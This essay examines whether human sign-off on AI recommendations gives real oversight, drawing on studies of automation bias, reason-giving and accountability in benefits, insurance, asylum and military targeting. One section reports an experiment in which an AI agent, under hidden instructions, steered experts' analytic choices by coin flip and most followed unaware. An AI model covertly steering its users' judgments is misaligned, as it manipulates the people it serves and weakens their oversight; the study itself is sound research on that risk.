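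Relying more on AI advice can still improve decisions if the advice is good, but accounts of this experiment differ on whether it did. In the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, one of the researchers says that AI assistance improved screening overall, with or without explanations. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to those of four experts, and that adding explanations removed the gain. With explanations, people passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. The two accounts may draw on different versions of the analysis.

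The explanations had the strongest effect on rejections. If the same thing happened in a benefits office, explanations would make officers readier to suspend payments, including payments to people who had done nothing wrong. It is far from certain that the result would carry over, because the study involved competition entries rather than people's incomes, and its benchmark was expert opinion rather than whether the inventions later worked.

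In a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions, expertise seems to have changed the effect of the tool's explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong, a pattern that physicians did not follow.

If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy whenever the tool was right more than about 62% of the time. Most tools in use are presumably more accurate than that. An agency could therefore add explanations, see overall accuracy rise and conclude that review had improved, even though its officers had become worse at catching the tool's errors.

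### Reviewers who help and overrides that hurt

People do sometimes correct faulty software. When the heart-sound system's accuracy dropped to 60%, then 50%, then zero, the participants outperformed the system in every block. Human review may also have prevented some of the false fraud accusations in Michigan.

AI help can also remove far more errors than it introduces. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested doctors who classified deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors' most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. Automation bias still occurred in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), where the junior doctors were right without the AI and wrong with it. Most of these were borderline cases, where the report was ambiguous or the categories overlapped.

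Other professionals keep to their own judgment even when the software is more accurate. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* looked at how cardiologists report a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases, while the AI system identified every severe case. With its help, the cardiologists worked faster and agreed with each other more, but their reporting patterns stayed much the same, particularly among the most experienced. They were not rubber-stamping the AI's findings, but some patients would have been better off if they had deferred to it.

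The heart-sound participants also worsened the results in the first block, where they scored 81% and the system alone would have scored 90%. The probation officers in the study that Huq cites worsened results too when they overrode a risk-assessment tool. In each case, people had the power to disagree but could not reliably tell when to use it.

Suppose a benefits officer working alone is right about 80% of files. If the software is right 90% of the time, always approving its recommendations is ten percentage points more accurate than always following the officer's own view. If a faulty update lowers the software's accuracy to 60%, the officer's own view is twenty points more accurate. The officer could do well in both situations by knowing which recommendations to doubt, or at least by noticing the drop. Most participants in the heart-sound study did not notice even a drop to zero.

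Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, since they catch a fair share of errors in some settings and expertise sometimes helps. But research from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to policies that rely on reviewers to catch errors, and it undermines two popular remedies, written explanations and having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the system was good and the second when it was bad.

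Green also argues that review can shield a bad system from scrutiny, which fits the Cigna case well. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctors' signatures made the denials appear to meet that requirement. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if the doctors were only rubber-stamping the software's output, they would have difficulty complying with the state's law.

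### Why signers approve

Workload is the most obvious cause, but it is often the employer's choice. Former Cigna executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper than reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. By those figures, the plan made financial sense only if the doctors did not read the files. Cigna added the test. It also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

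The design of the screen can make approval the easier choice even when the signer has time to read. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. Its training materials mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents about the tool that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

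The Home Office told the ICO that staff consider every recommendation, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC does not make automated decisions. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges how the tool processes migrants' personal data. The documents are evidence of an incentive, but they do not establish how often officials give in to it or how many wrong recommendations they accept.

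Such a rule would take up a lot of the invented benefits officer's time. If explaining a refusal takes four minutes on top of the usual two, an officer who refuses 30 of the day's 240 suspensions spends three hours on those cases and has about 86 seconds for each of the other 210. Requiring a short explanation for approvals too would remove the imbalance, but it would leave even less time for reading unless the office also assigned the officer fewer cases.

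*The penalty for disagreeing* can also come from managers or from pay. Some managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides, and in the Nevada plan a referee who revised the AI's draft would trigger an investigation. Pay had a similar effect in a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in Rand (2026). Participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. With one click, they could see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to look, and they were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

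Automation bias can occur without any of these pressures. The people listening to heart sounds could replay each recording as often as they liked, and no manager penalised them for disagreeing, but they still gave up correct answers. A smaller queue would give a benefits officer time to open the file, but the officer might still trust the software over the file.

In a real office, the reasons caseworkers approve a software recommendation are hard to separate. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish profiling system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which caseworkers supervise software. It identifies four kinds of influence on their oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. A caseworker who left a profile unchanged may have trusted the score, feared a manager or seen no point in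 changing it, but all three are recorded as approvals in the official figure.

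## Reason-giving: whether the stated reasons are the signer's own

Suppose an agency stops a claimant's payment and sends a letter citing a £400 transfer that looked like undeclared wages. That explanation should meet three separate requirements. There should be a good reason for the suspension, which here means the money really was wages. The agency should tell the claimant the reason, and it should be the reason the officer acted on.

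An officer who clicks "approve" without reading the case can still meet the demands for a good reason and an explanation. If the transfer was in fact wages and the software fills in a clear template, the claimant receives a sound reason in plain English under the officer's name. But the officer never thought about the transfer, and approved the decision because it was next in the queue or because the software is usually right, reasons that don't appear in the letter.

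Even when the stated reason is a good one, it matters whether the officer acted on it, because the claimant may dispute it. Suppose the £400 was a loan from a sister, and the claimant sends proof. If the officer acted on the transfer, the proof removes the case for suspension and the officer should restore the payment. But if the officer acted on the software's recommendation, the proof leaves that recommendation in place, because the stated reason played no part in the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count the loss of a meaningful chance to contest a decision among the harms of human involvement that is only apparent.

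An officer could avoid the mismatch by writing candidly, "I suspended your payment because a program that is right in 90% of cases recommended it." That would be the officer's real reason, and perhaps not a foolish one. Most claimants would still be justifiably outraged, because the reason concerns the program's record rather than anything they did, so they could dispute it only by auditing the program.

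### Reaching a result and endorsing one

On a *strict view*, the reasons in the letter are the officer's own only if the officer reached the result through them, by looking at the bank statement first and concluding from it that the payment should stop. On an *endorsement view*, reasons that someone else drafted become the officer's own once the officer has examined them critically and accepted them.

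Judges are a good test of the two views, since law clerks often draft their opinions. Imagine three judges in the same eviction case. Judge Adams hears the arguments, decides for the tenant because the landlord gave notice too late, and tells the clerk to write that up. Judge Brown is undecided until the clerk's draft arrives, then rereads the lease, tests the draft against the landlord's best reply, and agrees with it. Judge Clark finds the draft well written and signs it. On both the strict view and the endorsement view, the stated reasons are Adams's own and are not Clark's. They are Brown's own only on the endorsement view.

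It seems wrong to fail Brown, because where a belief came from is separate from what now supports it. Someone who hears from a friend that a theorem is true and then works through the proof believes it because of the proof. The strict view would also fail a judge who senses early on which side should win and then finds, while writing the opinion, that the reasons are sound.

Still, the strict view guards against a real risk that people who already know the answer will easily think of reasons for it and may mistake this for scrutiny. Judge Clark might do this and sincerely report having "considered the draft carefully". A persuasive draft makes the problem worse, because well-written reasons can increase deference, as the competition-screening experiment showed.

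In the benefits office, the strict view is almost impossible to meet because every file in the officer's queue arrives with a recommendation to suspend, so the officer knows the proposed answer before opening it. The endorsement view is more practical. An officer who opens the bank statement, wonders whether the £400 was a loan, sees an employer's name beside it and agrees with the recommendation has made the reason their own, even though the software found the transfer. Reading "undeclared income likely" and thinking it sounds plausible is not enough. The endorsement view is the better of the two, but it needs a test of scrutiny that doesn't depend on the signer's own sense of having scrutinised the case.

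### How much scrutiny is enough

Reasons are supposed to let the affected person dispute a decision, so a natural test of whether the stated reasons are the signer's own is how the signer would respond to an objection. The signer must be able to answer it, and must be someone who would have changed the result if the objection had been good.

For the stated reasons to be the signer's own, the officer must be able to answer objections and be willing to change the decision when an objection is good. An officer who has an answer to everything but never withdraws a suspension is only defending a result. If the officer withdraws a suspension whenever a claimant protests, a bad objection works as well as a good one, so the stated reasons don't affect the outcome. The officer also needs the power to refuse the recommendation and have that refusal stand, or the response to the objection makes no difference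 to the claimant.

Degree 1, reading only the recommendation, clearly fails. Whether degree 2 is enough depends on the decision. It is probably enough for the £400 transfer. An officer who has checked the statement can answer the claim that the money was a loan by pointing to the employer's name. If the entry had said "loan from Amina", the officer would have refused the suspension. Forming an independent view of the whole file would add little.

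Degree 2 is less reliable when a recommendation is accurate but incomplete, as when it cites two unanswered letters but leaves out the hospital stay that explains them. An officer checking the recommendation considers only the objections it brings to mind, and so misses the best one.

Degree 2 is weaker still when more than one result would be reasonable. If suspending a payment and asking for more evidence were both defensible, an officer checking for mistakes would approve whichever one the software recommended. The officer's reasons would explain why that option was acceptable, but the software's recommendation would have determined the choice.

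Degree 2 can therefore satisfy this ground when the result depends on a fact that the recommendation identifies and the officer can look up. Degree 3 is necessary when the officer has to weigh considerations, or when the decisive fact could be anywhere in the file. Suspected fraud often involves both checking a fact and making a judgment, because it may be easy to establish that money arrived but much harder to judge whether the claimant meant to hide it.

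Even degree 3 does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the signer's own. In the heart-sound experiment, people who had recorded correct answers abandoned many of them when the system gave a different answer. An officer who first opposes a suspension and then approves it needs a reason for the change. If the only reason is that the software recommended suspension, a letter citing the £400 transfer again gives a reason that nobody acted on.

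### Experts who followed a coin flip

A recent experiment shows that people who defer to an AI system can give good reasons for the result. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people who analyse cause and effect professionally to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. Anthropic published the results on 27 October 2026 with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

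To reach a recommendation, the participants had to make four choices on which competent analysts could differ. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip that the participants did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

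Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. So in at least 72% of the choices, the participant would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and those who had always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

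The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because people who find an argument convincing normally repeat it without saying where they heard it. A participant who weighed the agent's case for yield per hectare and accepted it would satisfy the endorsement view, and could honestly repeat that case without mentioning the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were convinced or just went along.

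Many participants seem not to have scrutinised the agent's recommendations much. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the choices, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time. Switching can be a proper response to a good objection. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, so a participant who did not ask would hear only the case for the side picked by the coin.

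The set-up probably exaggerated the effect. The agent had instructions to advocate, there was only one task, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, but its effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. Even so, in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Ordinary agents have leanings too. Without instructions to favour anything, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

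When a benefits officer writes a paragraph of reasons after clicking to approve a suspension, it shows what the officer can say in favour of the suspension but is weak evidence of why the officer approved it. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes from the study that people's own reports of how far they relied on AI do not give a complete picture of its influence, so asking the officer directly may not help much. Turner's personal standard for signing an analysis is more useful. It requires being able to explain why the analysis's choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An officer who could do that for a suspension before clicking would come close to passing the objection test.

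### Sincere reasons built on a summary

An AI tool can also influence a decision without recommending anything, by selecting the facts that the decision-maker sees. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has piloted two tools that could do this in asylum cases. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one that summarises applicants' interview transcripts and another that finds and summarises information about conditions in particular countries. Officials still make the decisions. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament as *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris calls the interview tool an aid and says that officials cannot use it to decide a claim.

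Suppose an applicant explains on page 31 of a transcript that the police came to her home a second time and asked for her by name. A summary of the transcript mentions only the first visit. An official reads the summary and refuses the claim, because one visit two years ago does not suggest that she is still in danger. The official believes this reason, acts on it and states it in the refusal letter.

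The official is sincere and may have thought hard, but cannot answer the obvious objection, "What about the second visit?", and might have granted the claim if they had known about that visit. They formed an independent view, as degree 3 requires, but of the summary instead of the file. Anyone judging such a sign-off therefore has to find out whether the official read the transcript as well as the summary.

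Omissions like this are a central concern of *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. The lawyers stress that both tools write new text instead of just organising the original, and that the interview summaries do not show which part of the transcript each statement comes from. Applicants don't see the summaries, and the Home Office has said it will not tell them about the tool. The applicant, who is the person most likely to notice that the second visit is missing, therefore cannot point it out before the decision.

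It is hard to tell how often summaries leave out something important. In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after that, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but even an accurate summary has to leave things out, and which facts matter depends partly on doubts the official has not had yet. For example, the second visit might look like a repetition until someone wonders whether the danger has passed.

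The Home Office says officials must still review the full transcript. If they do, they can find the second visit themselves, which removes most of the worry. The lawyers suspect that officials will rely on the summaries, since reading everything carefully would save little time. In the pilot, the interview tool reportedly saved 23 minutes per case, which fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it. The Home Office says transcripts can be 50 pages or longer. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, 50 pages take an hour to read, so an official could save 23 minutes by skipping more than a third of the transcript, or by reading all of it and taking fewer notes.

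The pilot also found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the lawyers say it seems to have checked only whether officials reached each outcome in similar proportions with and without the tools. Two groups of officials could each refuse 40 claims out of 100 but refuse different people or overlook different facts. The lawyers would measure whether the summaries captured the facts that mattered, which is closer to what reason-giving requires.

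They also suggest a tool that indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index could miss a paragraph too, but it would direct the official to the applicant's own words. The lawyers are less concerned about a judge using an AI summary of long correspondence to prepare for a hearing, because the parties can correct misunderstandings at the hearing. Showing asylum applicants their summaries before the decision would let them do the same.

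### People rationalise too

A sceptic could object that this holds the signer to a standard that people do not meet even when they decide without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

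The experiment is a serious problem for the strict view. If experienced people can be wrong about what led them to a result, neither they nor anyone questioning them can easily confirm that the reasons they give are the real ones. Removing the software would not guarantee this either. An officer working alone might suspend a payment out of irritation at a rude letter and sincerely cite the bank statement as the reason.

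It does much less to excuse a nominal sign-off. The estate agents had information about the property, and presumably would have lowered their valuations if they had learned that the roof had collapsed. Their stated reasons were incomplete, but probably influenced their valuations. An officer who never opened the file hasn't formed any view of the bank statement that a hidden bias could distort.

The objection test also doesn't depend on people knowing why they decided as they did. An office could prepare pairs of invented files that are identical except that one contains a note showing that the £400 was a loan, and give the two versions to different officers with the same recommendation to suspend. If officers suspend 90% of the claimants without the note and 20% of those with it, the evidence about the transfer is clearly affecting their decisions. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the evidence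 has little effect, however well the officers write about the transfer afterwards. The result would describe the office as a whole, so it could not prove what happened in one claimant's case.

Software may also make rationalisation harder to correct. Ten officers working alone are unlikely to share all their prejudices, so a claimant who asks for a second opinion may get one free of the first officer's prejudice. If all ten use software with the same bias, the second officer may follow its recommendation too and sincerely give the same reasons.

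## Accountability: what the signer can fairly answer for

Suppose the £400 really was a loan from the claimant's sister, and the office restores the payment after three months. By then the claimant is £1,800 behind on rent. The claimant may want four things, each involving a different part of accountability: the name of someone to complain to (a *named person*), an explanation of why the payment stopped (a *duty to explain*), someone to blame (*fair blame*), and compensation for the arrears (*liability*, which can also mean a penalty).

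An officer who signed without reading can be named as the signer. They may also have to explain the decision, because the agency can tell them to answer the complaint, but the only explanation they can offer is the recommendation. Their liability depends on the law and their employment contract, either of which could make them liable for every mistake. That liability would not make it fair to blame them, since a rule could equally make whoever unlocked the building that morning liable for the arrears, and nobody would think that person had done wrong.

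### When blame is fair

Theories of moral responsibility usually require both control and knowledge. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a causal condition, that the person's actions must have led to the outcome, and an epistemic condition, that the person must have understood the situation well enough.

An officer with two minutes a case can refuse any suspension, so they could have prevented the one that caused the arrears. But reading all 240 files at 12 minutes each would take 48 hours, so they could not have prevented every such mistake. Similarly, a lifeguard with six beaches to watch could have saved any one swimmer by being on the right beach, but it would be harsh to blame them for being on another.

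The officer's lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. They probably know that some recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. That is enough to blame them fairly for some things, such as signing a letter that says "I have reviewed your case" or never telling a manager that the queue was impossible. It hardly justifies blaming them for the arrears, and an officer who complained in writing about the workload deserves even less blame.

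One could reply that the officer chose to trust the software. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) says that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result and can't blame the coin. The comparison fits an officer who clicks through 20 cases a day without reading them, but it fits the officer with 240 cases badly, because somebody else chose the software and set a workload that left little alternative to trusting it.

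### How blame reaches the signer

Managers and suppliers often don't get more of the blame than the officer, even if they had more control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

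Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but early news coverage concentrated on their errors and mentioned the control room's design late, if at all.

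The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how formal rules can have the same effect. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, no certified component has failed, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

Something similar could easily happen in the benefits office. The supplier promised 90% accuracy, so a wrong recommendation doesn't count as a malfunction. The manager gave the officer the power to refuse, so the procedure looks sound. An investigator who opens the claimant's file finds the officer's name and a click after twenty seconds. The 240-case queue is a staffing matter and isn't in the file, so the only departure from procedure the investigator can see is that the officer didn't read the case.

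Blaming the officer also leaves the cause in place. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the queue contains 12 wrong suspensions a day, and it will still contain 12 a day if the agency dismisses the officer and gives the queue to a successor.

Nobody has to plan any of this, but Wagner (2019) adds in *Liable, but Not in Control?* that organisations can gain from it. He calls a process *quasi-automated* if a human rubber-stamps the machine's decisions. One of his examples is software that picks out air passengers for police to search. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow them and become personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable framework holds the developers liable.

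Wagner attributes this partly to *binary liability*, the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Once a human has approved a decision, the organisation may escape the rules written for fully automated decisions and also have an employee to blame. Wagner therefore treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign that the human may be there mainly to take the blame. His other warning signs include too little time, training or information, and an operator who almost never disagrees with the machine. The benefits officer is short of time, and if they are also personally liable for mistakes, the arrangement looks a lot like quasi-automation.

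A signer can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as it takes a person to react. Elish adds that the car's original automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver, not Uber, faced criminal liability. It seems right to blame a driver for looking at a phone, but we should still ask who designed a system that relied on someone staying alert with nothing to do.

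The operator does not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press attributed them to a computer error. Elish points out that operators had no way to see the malfunction. She also notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A single wrongful suspension rarely makes the news, so a benefits officer is more likely to take the blame in an internal complaint, where nobody looks at the other 239 cases.

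### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to look beyond the nearest operator. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to apply more widely. They set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, which apply to the people and the machine together.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. If the relevant facts had been different, the result should have been different too. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed this condition. It did well, but when someone checked how it worked, they found that it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

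The fraud software might similarly have learned that people with irregular deposits often hide income, and so flag a loan from a sister. Suppose the agency's policy is to suspend payments only for deliberate concealment. The test under the tracking condition is whether the suspension would still have gone ahead if the bank statement had said "loan from Amina". If the officer signs without reading, the answer depends entirely on the software. The system fails if the software ignores the label, but could pass if the software reads such notes and responds to them properly. The system can therefore pass with an inattentive signer, but the signer contributes nothing to that result.

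The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

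The officer could easily be in the commanders' position. The officer knows whose name is on the letter, but may have no idea how often the software mistakes loans for wages. The developer may know the error rate but assume that officers catch the errors. A manager who has read an audit of the software and knows they will have to answer for the results would meet both requirements. The suspension would then trace back to the manager, even though the officer signed it. If there is no such person, the system fails the condition even with the officer's signature.

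Tracing can also base responsibility on what a person did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having started to drink. On this reasoning, an operator should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job properly, and designers should make that check possible. An officer who never asked about the error rate is therefore somewhat at fault, while one who asked and got no answer is much less so.

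Neither condition makes a decision right. A manager who knowingly used inaccurate software to save money could satisfy both and would be easy to blame, because the system would be doing what the manager wanted and the manager would understand the consequences.

### Whom people blame

Public judgments affect who bears the consequences of a mistake, though they do not settle what is fair. *In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, describes two experiments on these judgments. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

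In the experiment with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene in them, or had no part in them. Ratings were very similar whether the nurse had to authorise decisions or could only intervene. Giving the nurse no part changed the nurse's rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, and the ratings for the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. The AI system's rating hardly changed.

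The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but there was no detectable effect on the nurse's ratings. The effects were modest, at about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, after setting aside the other factors. Both experiments used a single invented hospital case, so the pattern may differ in a benefits office.

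Working with an AI system may even increase the blame a person gets. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, on scenarios in which a two-member team caused harm while processing bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. The scenarios gave no reason to think that either member was more at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human themselves. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which seemed to explain the effect.

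*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller difference in the same direction. When someone followed selfish advice, people shifted about two points less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one.

The person signing off may see their own responsibility differently. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system blocked those it rated unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all of them. Those with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those in any other group, while having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

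A benefits officer who can only approve or refuse a suspension is closest to the one-option group, which rejected the remaining action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because doing nothing would not have saved the drone, and they call such options pseudo-choices. Refusing a suspension is a better option because it keeps the claimant's payment going. But if the software sends the same case back the next morning, refusing becomes a pseudo-choice too.

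Together, these studies suggest that outsiders may blame signers for being close to a decision, but that signers do not feel responsible when they have little real choice, so the prospect of blame may not change what they do.

### A school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US forces bombed a school in Minab. They killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on an AI program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in the campaign.

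The software's role at Minab is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. In October the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

If Petraeus is right, there is a named person, at least in military records. Whether it is fair to blame that person depends on what they could have known. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the strike appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. Air Force Times reports a critic's view that nobody had updated the target data since a girls' school replaced a military headquarters at the site. The critic also said that the people responsible for verifying such data by then no longer had a role in the process.

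On that account, an approver could have studied the file carefully and still approved the strike. Neither checking the recommendation against the file (degree 2) nor forming an independent view of the file (degree 3) helps if the file contains the same mistake as the recommendation. The approver would have needed a recent photograph or someone whose job was to check. The blame would then belong largely to those who let the records go out of date or removed the checkers, though an approver who knew the checkers had gone would share it.

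Villar similarly argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that when software turns raw information into finished target profiles, the person approving them lacks the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. In her view, the approval is therefore only "nominal input" and does not amount to due care. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

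Others think this underestimates the people involved. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that analysts verify the intelligence and legal teams review it before a strike. If so, several people had a chance to notice the school, and each may deserve some blame. But if the review relied only on the faulty record, they would just have repeated the same check.

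Some defenders of military AI also hold that responsibility does not depend on the final approval. RUSI argues that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes that harm civilians even if no human explicitly decided on the strike. Karen Gibson, a lieutenant general and former intelligence director, said that accountability rests with a commander no matter how autonomous the weapon is, according to Air Force Times. Holding commanders accountable is a reasonable way to ensure that somebody explains a strike and faces consequences. But it does not show that the commander could have prevented the strike, and it gives little support to a nominal sign-off, since the commander would be just as accountable without one.

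### Liability without engagement

The same idea underlies a broader objection, that accountability doesn't require the signer to engage with the case at all. Under strict liability, a person or company has to pay for harm even when not at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that such liability needs only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Ministers also answer for decisions their staff prepared, so perhaps an officer can answer for 240 suspensions.

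This is correct about compensation, but compensation doesn't need a signer either. The agency can pay the claimant's £1,800 whoever approved the suspension, and is more likely than the officer to have the money. Compensation may not even require working out exactly who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the illness, so in 2006 the House of Lords divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. Parliament overrode that rule for this cancer the same year so that victims could claim the full amount from any one employer. Either rule could apply to an agency and its software supplier.

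Chiodo and colleagues think such rules will matter more as people and software work more closely together. In their view, a back-and-forth exchange makes a decision easier to explain but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. A single click at the end makes it obvious what the officer did, but the officer may still have had no fair chance to do better.

A better argument for holding the signer liable is that people take more care when they expect to suffer for mistakes. That is plausible for an officer who has 20 cases a day and spends spare time chatting instead of checking them. But the threat of blame can't give an officer with 240 cases more time to read them. That officer could spend more of the day on the riskiest files, which would help. They could also refuse to sign anything doubtful, which would protect some claimants but involve no more reading. Or they could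 hide mistakes that the office needs to know about.

Aviation has a partial answer to the last problem. Wagner describes an EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. A benefits office could adopt the same rule, which would protect an officer who reported approving a suspension too quickly but not one who made up a review.

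Liability can do more if it falls on whoever sets the workload. Suppose the agency must pay £1,800 for each wrongful suspension. Reading all 240 files would take six officers instead of one. If the five extra officers cost £1,000 a day in total, preventing one of the about 12 wrongful suspensions a day would cover their cost. However, the incentive weakens if few claimants complain, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The agency would therefore also have to compensate people whose suspensions its own audits found to be wrong, even if they had not complained.

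### How much engagement each part needs

The minimum depends on which part of accountability the sign-off is supposed to provide.

| Part | Minimum for the signer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Degree 0 | Any name gives the claimant someone to write to |
| Duty to explain | As for reason-giving, degree 2 for a fact the officer can look up and degree 3 for a judgment | An officer who has done less can only pass on the recommendation |
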